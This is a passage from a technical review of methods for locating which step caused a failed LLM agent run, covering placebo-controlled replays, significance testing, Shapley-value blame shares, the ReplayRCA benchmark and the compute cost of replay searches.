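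The logged run cannot serve as the baseline because the investigator chose it for having failed. Using it would mean assuming that the agents never recover. Resampling the step does not work as a placebo either, because the researcher's model may read the page correctly on the second attempt.

The placebo has to be at the same step as the correction, because a replay that starts earlier gives the agents more chances to do something differently. In *ReplayRCA*, the agents recovered in 3.5% of continuations on average when the testers repeated the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, compared with 27.7% from random steps.

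Raw success rates overstate the advantage of correcting early steps. Corrections in the first quarter of a run succeeded 66% of the time, while those in the last quarter (excluding the final step) succeeded 48% of the time. Placebos at the same steps succeeded 19% and 9% of the time, and subtracting these rates reduces the advantage of early corrections from 18 points to about 9. Some of the remaining gap may be due to differences between the failures in the two groups.

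The whole procedure for one suspect step is as follows:

1. Before starting, add the number of replays, and how to count replays that crash, to the written record of the correction.
2. Run the placebo replays and the corrected replays with the same restoration method, models and settings.
3. Use a new seed for each replay, or for each pair if the random numbers are shared.
4. Alternate between placebo and corrected replays, so that a busy server or an unannounced model update affects both.
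5. Report the number of successes and attempts for each, the difference in success rates, and an interval around that difference.
6. Count every step and correction tried, and demand stronger evidence as that number grows.

### Five out of five against one out of five

Suppose all five corrected replays succeed and one of the five placebo replays does. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the correction made no difference and the six successes fell at random among the ten replays. There are 210 ways to choose six replays out of ten. Five of them include all the corrected replays and one placebo replay, and another five include all the placebo replays and one corrected replay. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/210, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

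If one of the corrected replays had failed, the p-value would have been 0.21. With five replays in each group, the result can pass the threshold only if one group has at least four more successes than the other.

An interval shows the uncertainty more clearly. Wilson's method, a standard way to compute an interval for a proportion, gives 57% to 100% for the corrected replays and 4% to 62% for the placebos. Newcombe's method combines these into an interval of 19 to 96 percentage points for the difference. The correction probably helped, but its effect could be small or large.

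Shah uses Wilson intervals for the success rates and a bootstrap for the difference between them. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results and records how much the difference varies. With five replays in each group, the bootstrap interval can be too narrow, because any sample drawn from five successes also contains only successes. In this example, the interval runs from 40 to 100 percentage points.

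### How many replays are enough

The number of replays needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. For success rates p₁ with the correction and p₀ with the placebo, the usual formula for the number in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 0.05, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For rates of 50% and 30%, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives 93 replays in each group.

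| Success with placebo | Success with correction | Replays needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | about 15 |
| 30% | 50% | about 93 |
| 30% | 40% | about 356 |
| 10% | 73% (reminding the researcher to check the currency) | about 9 |
| 10% | 19% (redrawing the researcher's report) | about 240 |

The last two rows use the invented rates from the camera run. The formula is approximate for small numbers, and Fisher's exact test needs more replays, about 103 instead of 93 in the second row.

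Five replays in each group are therefore enough to detect only large effects. If the true rates are 50% and 30%, a test with five replays per group finds a significant benefit about 4% of the time. A result that is not significant does not show that the step was harmless, so the investigator should report the interval instead of "no effect".

Showing that an effect is negligible takes more data than detecting one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed an experiment with 288 restored states and three replays per condition in each state, but nobody has run it. They calculated that it could detect differences of about 8 to 10 points. Showing that two conditions differ by less than 5 points would take about 1,500 effectively independent pairs.

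### Allowing for the number of steps tried

Testing 20 harmless steps, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 steps, each p-value has to be below 0.0025. If all five replays with the corrected step succeed and one of five without it does, the result is far from significant at that threshold. Even five successes out of five against none out of five gives a p-value of 0.008, which is too high. Six out of six against none out of six would pass.

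Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Each different correction tried at the same step counts as another test.

An investigator can also use a first round of replays to choose a step, then test that step with new replays and leave the first round out of the final result. New replays are needed because the step that looked best in the first round probably benefited from luck. If 20 harmless steps each get five replays and the run recovers 20% of the time, there is a 70% chance that at least one step will show three or more recoveries. In a second round, that step would usually show a recovery rate of about 20%. Since the second round tests only one step, the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05 applies.

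### ReplayRCA: placebos across 62 failures

*ReplayRCA*, which Canale and Soulis built, includes a placebo in every score. In its after-the-fact track, the diagnosing model knows that the run failed but not why. The score for the tool call it proposes, called causal repair, is

(1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

where Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action and aₜ is the agent's original action. Both sums cover k = 5 continuations. No person or model judges the diagnosis.

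The failures come from a simulated online shop in which a single agent handles customers, orders, refunds, stock and e-mails through 15 tools. The tasks involve compensating customers for late deliveries, recalling faulty products and recording damaged stock. They contain traps such as an outdated policy, a second customer with the same name, or a delivery date that appears only in an image of handwriting. The outcome check compares the final state of the shop with the expected one, and refunds must match to the cent.

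To collect failures that were not due to bad luck, Canale and Soulis ran small models on the tasks 792 times and got 124 usable failures. They gave the agent two more attempts at each of these tasks and kept the 78 on which it failed at least two of its three attempts. They then replayed the agent's own first irreversible action five times in each run and discarded every run that recovered more than once. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

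Five replays are only a coarse filter. A run with a true recovery rate of 30% would pass it more than half the time, so it is still worth measuring the placebo again at each chosen step.

Thirteen models diagnosed the 62 failures. The table shows a selection.

| Diagnosing model | Success after its corrections | Causal repair, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 | +40 to +63 |
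| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | +48.4 | +38 to +59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 | +32 to +54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 | +26 to +47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 | +22 to +43 |
| None: random step repeated unchanged | 27.7% | −0.6 | −2 to 0 |

In the last row, a diagnoser that does nothing would appear to fix more than a quarter of the runs if the score counted only successes. Subtracting the placebo brings its score to about zero.

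The order of the models means little. None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after Holm's correction, not even the 19 points between first and last place. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth. According to the paper, detecting a 10-point difference between two models would take about 84 failures, and a 5-point difference about 337.

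More replays per failure would have helped less. Using one continuation instead of five changed a model's score by only 3.2 points on average. This applies to averages over many failures. When someone is diagnosing a single failure, how reliable the result is depends on the number of replays.

Another experiment tested the shortcut of always blaming the last step. The paper cites work by Naagarajan and Streif in which this shortcut agreed with the labels on existing benchmarks 67% to 96% of the time. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1, a drop of 17.1 points with an interval of 6 to 28. The score fell because correcting the last step worked less often. The placebo cannot explain the drop, because repeating the final action reproduces the failure and its success rate is zero.

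### One failure from the benchmark in detail

In one run, the agent had to pay a customer for late deliveries. It issued a series of refunds, sent the customer an e-mail at step 43 and finished at step 44. The outcome check found that the required e-mail was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these corrections, to which the last column adds p-values from Fisher's exact test:

| Correction | Number of models | Success with correction | Success with placebo | p-value |
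|---|---|---|---|---|
| New e-mail at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| New e-mail at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.21 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Issue a larger refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.17 |

Only the new e-mails that succeeded in every replay reach the usual significance threshold individually, and they would miss it after adjusting for 13 diagnoses. The combined evidence is much stronger. The seven models' e-mails succeeded in all 35 replays, while four of the five placebo replays failed. All four failures would fall among the placebos by chance only about once in 18,000 times. The main weakness is that all seven comparisons share the same five placebo replays.

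The placebos at steps 42 and 43 also differ, with three successes at step 42 and one at step 43. Repeating the refund at step 42 lets the agent write the e-mail afresh, and it seems to get it right fairly often. Repeating step 43 sends the faulty e-mail again, so the agent has to notice the problem and send another. The larger refund at step 42 would seem slightly worse than no change if compared with the step 43 placebo, but compared with its own placebo it seems to have done real harm, which is plausible because the agent cannot take back a refund. With five replays each, though, chance could also explain the difference.

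### How far the benchmark's results carry over

The score of +51.3 does not estimate how many ordinary failures a model could repair, because Canale and Soulis removed the failures that recovered easily. Of the remaining 62, 41 came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 62 took place in one simulated shop, and none came from recording damaged stock. The benchmark includes no teams of agents. It also rewards any correction that rescues the run, whether or not the failure began at that step.

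Each model diagnosed each failure only once, so the intervals do not include variation between repeated diagnoses. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them and scored +33.5, compared with +37.1 the first time.

The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 first attempts at late-delivery tasks, it produced only three failures that persisted over repeated attempts. Placebo replays of those three succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none was usable. When placebo replays succeed 80% of the time, even a perfect correction can add only 20 percentage points, and detecting that gain would take about 35 replays in each group.

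## Naming a step when several affect the outcome

Comparing corrected replays with placebos measures the effect of one suspect step. Often several steps affect the outcome, and the investigator has to compare them. In the camera run, the researcher misreported a price at step 4, and the checker failed to catch the error at step 9. Correcting either step would have made the run succeed.

Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the run fails only if both steps go wrong. Each has a 30% chance of going wrong when its model resamples it, independently of the other. The remaining eight steps pass on whatever they receive.

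### Why a harmless step can seem to matter

If the investigator redraws step 4, the agents also regenerate every later step, including the checker's review. The new run fails only if both mistakes happen again, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The logged run failed, so its failure rate counts as 1. Redrawing step 4 therefore lowers the failure rate by 0.91, while redrawing step 9 lowers it by 0.70, to 0.30.

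The planner's request for both prices at step 1 was harmless, but redrawing it also produces a new report and a new review, so the failure rate falls by 0.91, the same drop as for step 4.

| Step redrawn, with everything after it | Failure rate | Drop from the logged run |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 (harmless) | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 4 (researcher misreports the price) | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 (harmless) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
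| 9 (checker misses the error) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 (planner sends the answer) | 1.00 | 0 |

The size of the drop therefore cannot separate the faulty steps from the harmless ones. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves the same for a four-step mathematical model in which two steps have no influence on the outcome. One of these always has the same effect as the decisive step, whichever run the investigator starts from. More replays don't help, because the two effects are equal.

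### Causal Agent Replay and its latest-step rule

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, which works on runs by a single agent, can change a step in five ways. To attribute a failure, it redraws steps from the same model, which Shah calls the null intervention because only the random draw changes. For each step, the tool keeps the earlier steps as logged, redraws the step and runs the agent forward several times. It then reports the failure rate and the difference from the logged run, each with a confidence interval.

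Shah's "point-of-commitment" rule names the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. Shah reasons that this is the last point at which deciding again could still rescue the run. In the camera run, the rule picks step 9. In Shah's refund example, it picks the decision to refund, because redrawing the later tool call should change little.

The step the rule picks can depend on the number of replays. Suppose the planner, when redrawn at step 10, detects the wrong price 2% of the time. With 20 replays, the interval for step 10 would almost certainly include zero, and the rule would pick step 9. With 400 replays, the interval would usually exclude zero, and the rule would pick step 10 even though that step hardly affects the outcome.

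If redrawing a step always produces the same action, the step's effect under Mahale's measures is zero, even if the step was decisive. Mahale therefore recommends checking how often the redraw changed the action when interpreting a zero.

### Earliest step or latest step

In the camera run, the earliest-step rule of Zhang and colleagues assigns the failure to the researcher at step 4, while Shah's latest-step rule assigns it to the checker at step 9.

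Each rule suits its own kind of replay. Zhang and colleagues replace a mistake with a correct action, so the harmless request at step 1 is not a candidate. If an investigator applied their rule to redraws, it would pick step 1, because redrawing that step usually makes the run succeed. If an investigator applied Shah's rule to corrections, it would always pick step 10, because someone can always correct the final answer there.

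The earliest decisive error is where the failure could first have been prevented, while the latest step with a reliable effect is where the agents lost their last chance to recover. A developer might want to fix either one. Blaming only the checker would be odd, though, because its only mistake was failing to catch another agent's error.

Mahale tested how often the choice of rule matters, using 60 random runs of the four-step model, in which one step retrieves information and a later one usually acts on it. Shah's rule picked the later step in all 60 runs. Mahale's own measure, which reuses the original run's random draws for everything after the changed step, found that the retrieval step had the largest effect in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule locates the point where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure locates the step whose own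 action made the difference.

### Dividing the effect between steps

Another approach is to give each step a share of the blame instead of naming one. The effects in the table cannot serve as shares. The effects of steps 4 and 9, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 0.91. Redrawing step 4 also redraws step 9, so adding their effects counts the checker's contribution twice.

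Changing one step while holding the other fixed doesn't solve this. Redrawing either step while the other stays wrong lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.30, an effect of 0.70, so the two effects add up to 1.40. If the other step has already been redrawn, each effect is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and they add up to 0.42.

The Shapley value, the rule from game theory that also divided blame between the clinician and the AI, averages over these possibilities. It starts from the failure rate for every combination of steps that the investigator could hold as logged:

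| Held as logged | Redrawn | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Steps 4 and 9 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Step 4 | Step 9 | 0.30 |
| Step 9 | Step 4 | 0.30 |
| Steps 4 and 9 | Neither | 1.00 |

The investigator then adds the logged steps one at a time and records how much each raises the failure rate. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Step 4 adds | Step 9 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
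| Step 4, then step 9 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Step 9, then step 4 | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The two shares add up to the total effect. The eight harmless steps get a share of zero, because keeping them as logged never changes the failure rate.

Ten steps have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders. The tool pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise. This works well in the camera run, where step 4 adds 0.21 in one order and 0.70 in the reverse, so each pair averages 0.455, with some variation because the replays are random.

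The same combination of held steps can come up in many orders. Shah's tool re-estimates the combination's failure rate each time, because reusing an earlier estimate would make the shares look more certain than they are. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), a study of Shapley values for explaining language model outputs, storing results is faster and guarantees that the shares add up, but it hides the model's randomness. With fresh draws, the shares may not add up exactly, even after many repetitions.

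A harder problem is that some combinations are unrealistic. To hold step 9 while redrawing step 4, the investigator must insert the checker's logged approval into a run where the researcher may now have reported the right price. The logged approval would then be for "shop A, 480 euros" when the draft says "shop B, 450 euros". Mahale measured a similar mismatch in the four-step model. When the changed step came out differently from the original, the model would have chosen the logged later action only about 10% of the time.

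### What equal shares mean

Averaged over both orders, the logged versions of steps 4 and 9 each raised the failure rate by 0.455. These shares are not the probabilities that each step caused the failure. They add up to 0.91 instead of 1 because a fresh run would have failed 9% of the time anyway.

They also measure each step against what the same agent usually does, not against good work. Suppose the researcher misreports the price only 10% of the time when redrawn, while the checker misses the error 90% of the time. A fresh run still fails 9% of the time, but the shares change:

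- Step 4 gets ½ [(0.90 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.10)] = 0.855.
- Step 9 gets ½ [(0.10 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.90)] = 0.055.

If each step is compared with its usual behavior, a checker that misses nine errors in ten seems to deserve almost no blame for missing another. Replacing it might still be the best way to reduce failures.

Equal shares do not show that both mistakes were necessary for the failure, because two mistakes that could each have caused it alone would also get equal shares if they were equally likely. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related case where every agent has an identical copy. Removing one agent has no effect because its copy does the same work, so testing agents one at a time makes them all look unimportant. A reasonable division gives an agent and its copy equal credit.

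Responsibility can also be measured without dividing it into shares. Under the measure proposed in Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, each person who voted for the winner of an election is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. The researcher and the checker resemble the winner's voters in the 6–5 election, since a change by either would have reversed the result, even if they share the blame.

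Shares of blame are also a poor basis for rewarding or penalising agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) shows that blame based on the Shapley value does not reliably give agents an incentive to perform better.

### How far the validation goes

Shah tested both methods on small synthetic models in which he had planted the cause. In a three-step model with a decisive middle step, the latest-step rule picked that step, and redrawing the third step had no significant effect.

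The other model fails only if two steps both go wrong. Its true total effect is 0.91, which corresponds to each redrawn step having a 30% chance of going wrong, as in the camera example. Each step's exact share is therefore 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third, harmless step, and they summed to 0.909. In the same test, the effects of redrawing single steps added up to more than the true total.

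These tests show that the calculations are correct when the cause is simple and known. They don't show how well the tool works on long runs by real agents. Besides the reliance on simulated tools, Shah acknowledges these limits:

- The effect of a step includes everything that changes after it, and the tool cannot isolate the step's direct effect.
- A language model that judges success or failure adds its own errors, so Shah prefers fixed rules.

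- Fewer replays make the Shapley estimates less precise.

Real runs have no deliberately inserted error to check an answer against, but an investigator can at least check whether two sets of replays agree. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) did this with a single agent in the household environment ALFWorld, using 27,520 continuations from 172 steps in 43 runs. At each step, it compared the logged action with four alternatives by running 16 continuations of each, then repeated the whole test with new random seeds.

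The effect sizes in the two sets agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74, but the rankings of the steps agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.33. The rankings agreed better within individual runs, where the median rank correlation was 0.60, though Zhang could calculate one for only 29 runs. In the second set, only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. Zhang's comparison differs from Shah's redraws, but it suggests that 16 replays per action are often too few to tell which step mattered most.

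### Following the chance of success through the run

Comparing each redraw with a placebo, which repeats the original step and generates the rest afresh, prevents harmless steps from seeming to matter. At step 1, the planner's request, the run fails 9% of the time with either the placebo or the redraw, so the difference is zero. At step 4, the run fails 30% of the time with the placebo and 9% with the redraw, a difference of 21 percentage points. At step 9, it always fails with the placebo and fails 30% of the time with the redraw, a difference of 70 points.

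| Measure | Step 4 | Step 9 | Harmless steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw compared with the logged run | 0.91 | 0.70 | Up to 0.91 |
| Redraw compared with a placebo | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Redraw with later random draws kept from the logged run | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0 |

Keeping the later random draws, as Mahale does, also gives harmless steps an effect of zero. But this is hard with language models once their texts diverge, and a step with zero effect is not necessarily harmless. In the four-step model, the decisive step had an effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect influences cancelled out.

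The placebo differences add up to 0.91 and match the Shapley calculation for the order in which the steps happened. They avoid the unrealistic combinations because the investigator never holds a later step fixed while redrawing an earlier one. The disadvantage is that they put more weight on the later mistake. The researcher's error gets only 0.21 because the checker could still have caught it. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of 0.21 would take about 55 replays in each group.

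In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed runs of one coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. They restored each run at many points and estimated the chance of success from each point, using about 331 continuations per run. The drop between two consecutive points measures how much the steps between them hurt the run. In one run, the estimated chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a routine file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

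In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the loss was spread over several steps, so naming one would be misleading. A weaker agent showed a similar split, with 20 sudden failures and 40 gradual ones. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%.

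Shen and colleagues found the point of no return more dependable. This is the earliest step after which they could be reasonably confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%. It is close to the step that Shah's rule is meant to find, and it came a median of six steps after the largest drop in that chance. On runs like these, the latest-step rule would probably pick a step well after the one that most reduced the chance of success.

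Part of the loss may also come from the agent running out of steps. Each continuation had only the steps left from a 100-step limit, and 31% of them used them all. When Shen and colleagues repeated ten of the measurements with the full limit, the step with the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in only six.

### Shapley values calculated from logs

Shah and Shen and colleagues estimate every failure rate by running the agent. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* instead calculates Shapley values from logs of multi-agent runs and assigns them to agents, not steps. Without new runs, an investigator would know only one of the four failure rates in the camera example, the 1.00 for holding both steps as logged. The investigator would have to estimate the other three with a model of how the agents affect one another.

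The method builds that model by taking the flow of data between agents and reversing every link. The paper's reason is that information flows in the opposite direction to the causes of poor performance. Its example doesn't support this, because an agent that collects bad data causes a later agent's analysis to fail, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data. The method then scores each agent by multiplying its Shapley value by the predicted improvement if that agent had performed normally. A separate stage ranks the steps using simulated corrections and features such as technical difficulty and timing.

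On the Who&When logs, the method picked the labelled step in 36.2% of the short runs and 18.2% of the long ones, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% for GPT-4o reading step by step. Without the Shapley values, its accuracy on the short runs fell to 24.5%. The values therefore help predict which step a human annotator will choose, but nobody compared them with executed replays to check whether they measure what each agent contributed to the failure. The paper used 80% of the logs for training and 10% for validation, which left only about 18 for testing.

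Only one test reran the agents, on 50 failed runs that had been repaired. After repairs based on the method's diagnoses, 37.8% of the runs succeeded, compared with 18.3% after random changes. This is evidence that the diagnoses and the repairs written from them were useful together, but it does not test the Shapley values separately.

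## Keeping the number of replays affordable

A failed run offers many steps to test, and each test needs many replays. The total number of steps that the agents have to execute is

C = m × K × A × L,

where m is the number of candidate steps and K is the number of continuations in each arm. A is the number of arms, which is two if the investigator runs both a correction and a placebo. L is the average number of steps left in the run after the candidate step.

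### What a full search costs

Testing every step of a failed 60-step run with five corrected and five placebo continuations takes 60 × 5 × 2 = 600 continuations. If each continuation also ends at step 60, an average of 29.5 steps remain after the changed step, so the agents execute about 17,700 steps, roughly 300 times as many as in the original run. The number of steps executed in a full search grows with the square of the run's length, because a longer run has more steps to test and more steps left after each one.

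| Search of a 60-step run | Continuations | Steps executed | Multiple of the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 5 per arm | 600 | 17,700 | 295 |
| Three steps, 5 per arm | 30 | about 900 | 15 |
| Three steps, 93 per arm | 558 | about 16,500 | 274 |
| Shapley values from 50 random orders, 5 runs per combination | 15,000 | 457,500 | 7,625 |

The third row uses the number of replays needed to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 30% one. Testing three steps well enough to detect a moderate effect takes slightly less computation than a superficial search of the whole run. The figures for three steps assume that the steps are near the middle of the run. If they are steps 5, 10 and 15, five continuations per arm take 1,500 steps instead of 900.

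Sampled Shapley values require far more replays because every random order of the 60 steps involves measuring the failure rate for 60 combinations of held and redrawn steps. Shah's tool therefore stops when it has used up a fixed budget. Shah rejects the common shortcut of stopping partway through an order once the failure rate is close to its final value, because this can skip a decisive late step. With three candidate steps there are eight combinations, few enough to measure them all.

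Token use grows faster than the number of steps because a model normally rereads the whole history before each step. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps, and their logs average 14,347 tokens in the form that the diagnosing model reads. If such a log grows evenly, the model reads nearly half a million tokens in the original run and about 200 million in a full search with five continuations per arm. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, diagnosing one failure would cost about $200. Caching lowers this cost because continuations from the same step share a prefix. Published cost figures are scarce, and neither Shah nor the AgenTracer paper gives one.

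### Shared baselines and saved states

An investigator who redraws steps instead of correcting them can halve the number of continuations, from 600 to 300. A placebo at step 19 repeats that step and lets the agents continue. A redraw of step 20 also lets them continue from the end of step 19, so one set of continuations can serve as both. However, an unlucky set then makes step 19 look more harmful and step 20 less harmful. Sharing continuations this way does not work with substituted corrections, because each corrected replay starts from a different message.

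When Shen and colleagues measured their coding agent's chance of success, they saved an image of its environment every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. To continue from any other point, they started from the nearest earlier image and re-executed the recorded commands in between. Saved images reduce the time spent running tools but not the number of model calls, so they help most when the agent's commands are slow. The researchers also graded identical code patches only once.

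The testers tried to rebuild 94 runs but could not rebuild 24 of them because commands printed values that changed from one execution to the next. They excluded those 24, so their results cover only runs that can be rebuilt exactly.

*VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software around coding agents, narrows the set of candidate steps without calling a model. It re-executes subsets of a failed run's recorded commands and edits in a fresh environment, and accepts a subset if the same tests fail. This shows which actions were enough to produce the faulty code, but not what the agent would have done differently after a correction. In 5 of the 235 accepted subsets, the same tests failed without any edit by the agent, so there was no harmful edit to find.

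### Shortlists from a model that reads the log

Having a language model read the log and name a few suspect steps takes little compute. In *ReplayRCA*, a diagnosis takes one reading of the log and at most 64,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer, and testing it takes ten continuations. DoVer also tests only the steps named in its debugger's hypotheses, with three runs for each.

The model may leave the cause off the list. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. The researchers then measured that chance just before and just after 95 of the marked steps, and it did not drop at 64 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

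This is weaker evidence against shortlists than it appears, because a mistake that the agent nearly always makes causes almost no drop, even if correcting it would rescue the run. *ReplayRCA* scores corrections instead of drops, and the best models' corrections rescued the run in about half of the continuations. Models that read logs may therefore be better at finding a step worth correcting than at finding the step where the agent lost its chance of success.

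Pooling the steps that different models suspect can help, but only if the models suspect different steps. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra marked the same step in 52 of 57 logs, so using both adds almost nothing to the list of suspects. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked the same step in 21 of the 57.

### Sets of steps with a coverage guarantee

A model's shortlist of steps comes with no estimate of how often it misses the cause. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, ICML, 2026) describes a method for multi-agent runs that returns an unbroken stretch of steps containing the labelled error with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases with known answers.

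One version keeps the start of the run and drops the end:

1. A language model scores every step by how likely it is to be the decisive error.
2. For each past log with a labelled error, the method adds up the scores from the first step to the error and divides by the length of the log.
3. It sorts these totals and takes one near the 80% point as the threshold. With nine past logs, this is the eighth smallest.
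4. In a new log, it keeps adding steps from the start until one more would push the total over the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.08 and the first six steps of the camera run score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The first five scores add up to 0.7, or 0.07 when divided by ten steps. Adding the sixth gives 0.10, which is above the threshold, so the method returns steps 1 to 5, which include the researcher's report. Other versions keep the end of the run or cut from both sides.

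The guarantee holds on average over runs that resemble the past ones, even when the model's scores are poor, but poor scores make the sets larger. On the Who&When logs, the best version removed 31% of the steps at 80% coverage. The number of executed steps falls by less than that, because this version keeps the early steps, which have the longest continuations. In the 60-step run, dropping the last 19 steps reduces the number of executed steps by only about 10%.

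The sets were smaller on synthetic runs in which the researchers concentrated the errors in one third of the log. When most errors were in the first third, the method removed up to 71% of the steps using scores from GPT-4o-mini. That model alone picked the right step no more often than chance, so most of the reduction must come from knowing where errors usually fall. The guarantee also concerns the labelled step, so it depends on the labels being accurate, and it assumes that each failure has a single decisive error.

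Feng and colleagues used the sets to choose where to restart failed runs by a team of agents on mathematics problems. Restarting at the first step of the set, with a summary of the failed attempt, succeeded 68% to 77% of the time. Restarting at the single most suspicious step succeeded 67% to 76% of the time, so neither method was clearly better.

### A predictor that decides where to spend replays

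Another approach is to run many replays once and train a fast predictor on the results. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, did this with 163,815 events from 37 groups of logs. To label an event, their replay program removes it, runs the rest of the log again and measures how much the outcome and the later steps change. The predictor then ranks the events in a new log without replaying it, using 13 features such as how central an event is in the flow of messages, whether an agent stored it in memory and whether the agents disagreed. It uses no language model and takes milliseconds.

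The test measured how many of the five most influential events were among the predictor's first five choices. On groups of logs it had not seen in training, the predictor found 93% of them. An earlier version with fixed weights found 73%, a random choice 45%, and choosing the last five events 29%. Replaying an average of 11.8 events per log found 91%. For the 60-step run, testing five suggested steps with five continuations per arm would require about 1,500 executed steps, a twelfth of the full search.

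Results will probably be weaker in practice. Most of the logs came from datasets of questions, summaries and small programming tasks that the researchers had converted into agent logs. Choosing events at random also worked well, so finding the influential events in these logs was much easier than finding one step among 60. The replays were deterministic, and they removed events instead of correcting them. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of intervention would require new training.

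They also trained a similar predictor on the human labels in Who&When. It identified the labelled step in 36.5% of the short logs and 24.1% of the long ones, similar to the accuracy of much larger models. Always picking the longest step was correct in 19.0% of the long logs, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.

### Stopping early

The investigator can run the five corrected continuations first and skip the placebos if none succeeds, because the correction then cannot have shown a benefit. This skips the placebos at 84% of harmless steps if those steps recover 3.5% of the time, but at only 20% if they recover 28% of the time. It will sometimes miss a correction that helps, since one that raises the success rate to 30% still fails five times in a row 17% of the time. Running the arms one after the other, rather than alternating them, also makes it more likely that a busy server or a model update will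 affect one arm more than the other.

Checking a flip with a second replay takes little extra compute, because the investigator needs it only when the first replay succeeds. *VERSE* counts a repair only if both succeed. If each replay has a 20% chance of recovering on its own, a useless correction passes this test 4% of the time.

Stopping the whole search at the first flip saves more computation but is more likely to end the search before it reaches the decisive error. Suppose that error is at step 15 of 60 and the investigator replays each step once, starting from the first. Reaching it takes 15 replays and 780 executed steps, only 13 times as many steps as the original run. But the replays of the 14 harmless steps before it must all fail. If each has a 3.5% chance of succeeding by luck, the search stops too early in 39% of cases. If the chance is 20%, it stops too early in 96%.

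### Halving the search range

Bisection seems the obvious way to reduce the number of replays. The investigator restores the run at its midpoint, lets the agents continue several times, and measures how often they succeed. If they still have a good chance, the step that caused the failure came later, and if they don't, it came earlier. The investigator then repeats the test on the half that contains that step. Six rounds are enough for a run of 60 steps.

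This works only if the chance of success falls once and stays low. In the camera run with two mistakes, the chance is 91% before the researcher's report, 70% after it and zero after the checker's approval. A search for the point where the chance falls below 80% ends at step 4, but with a threshold of 50% it ends at step 9, so the investigator's choice of threshold determines which step is blamed.

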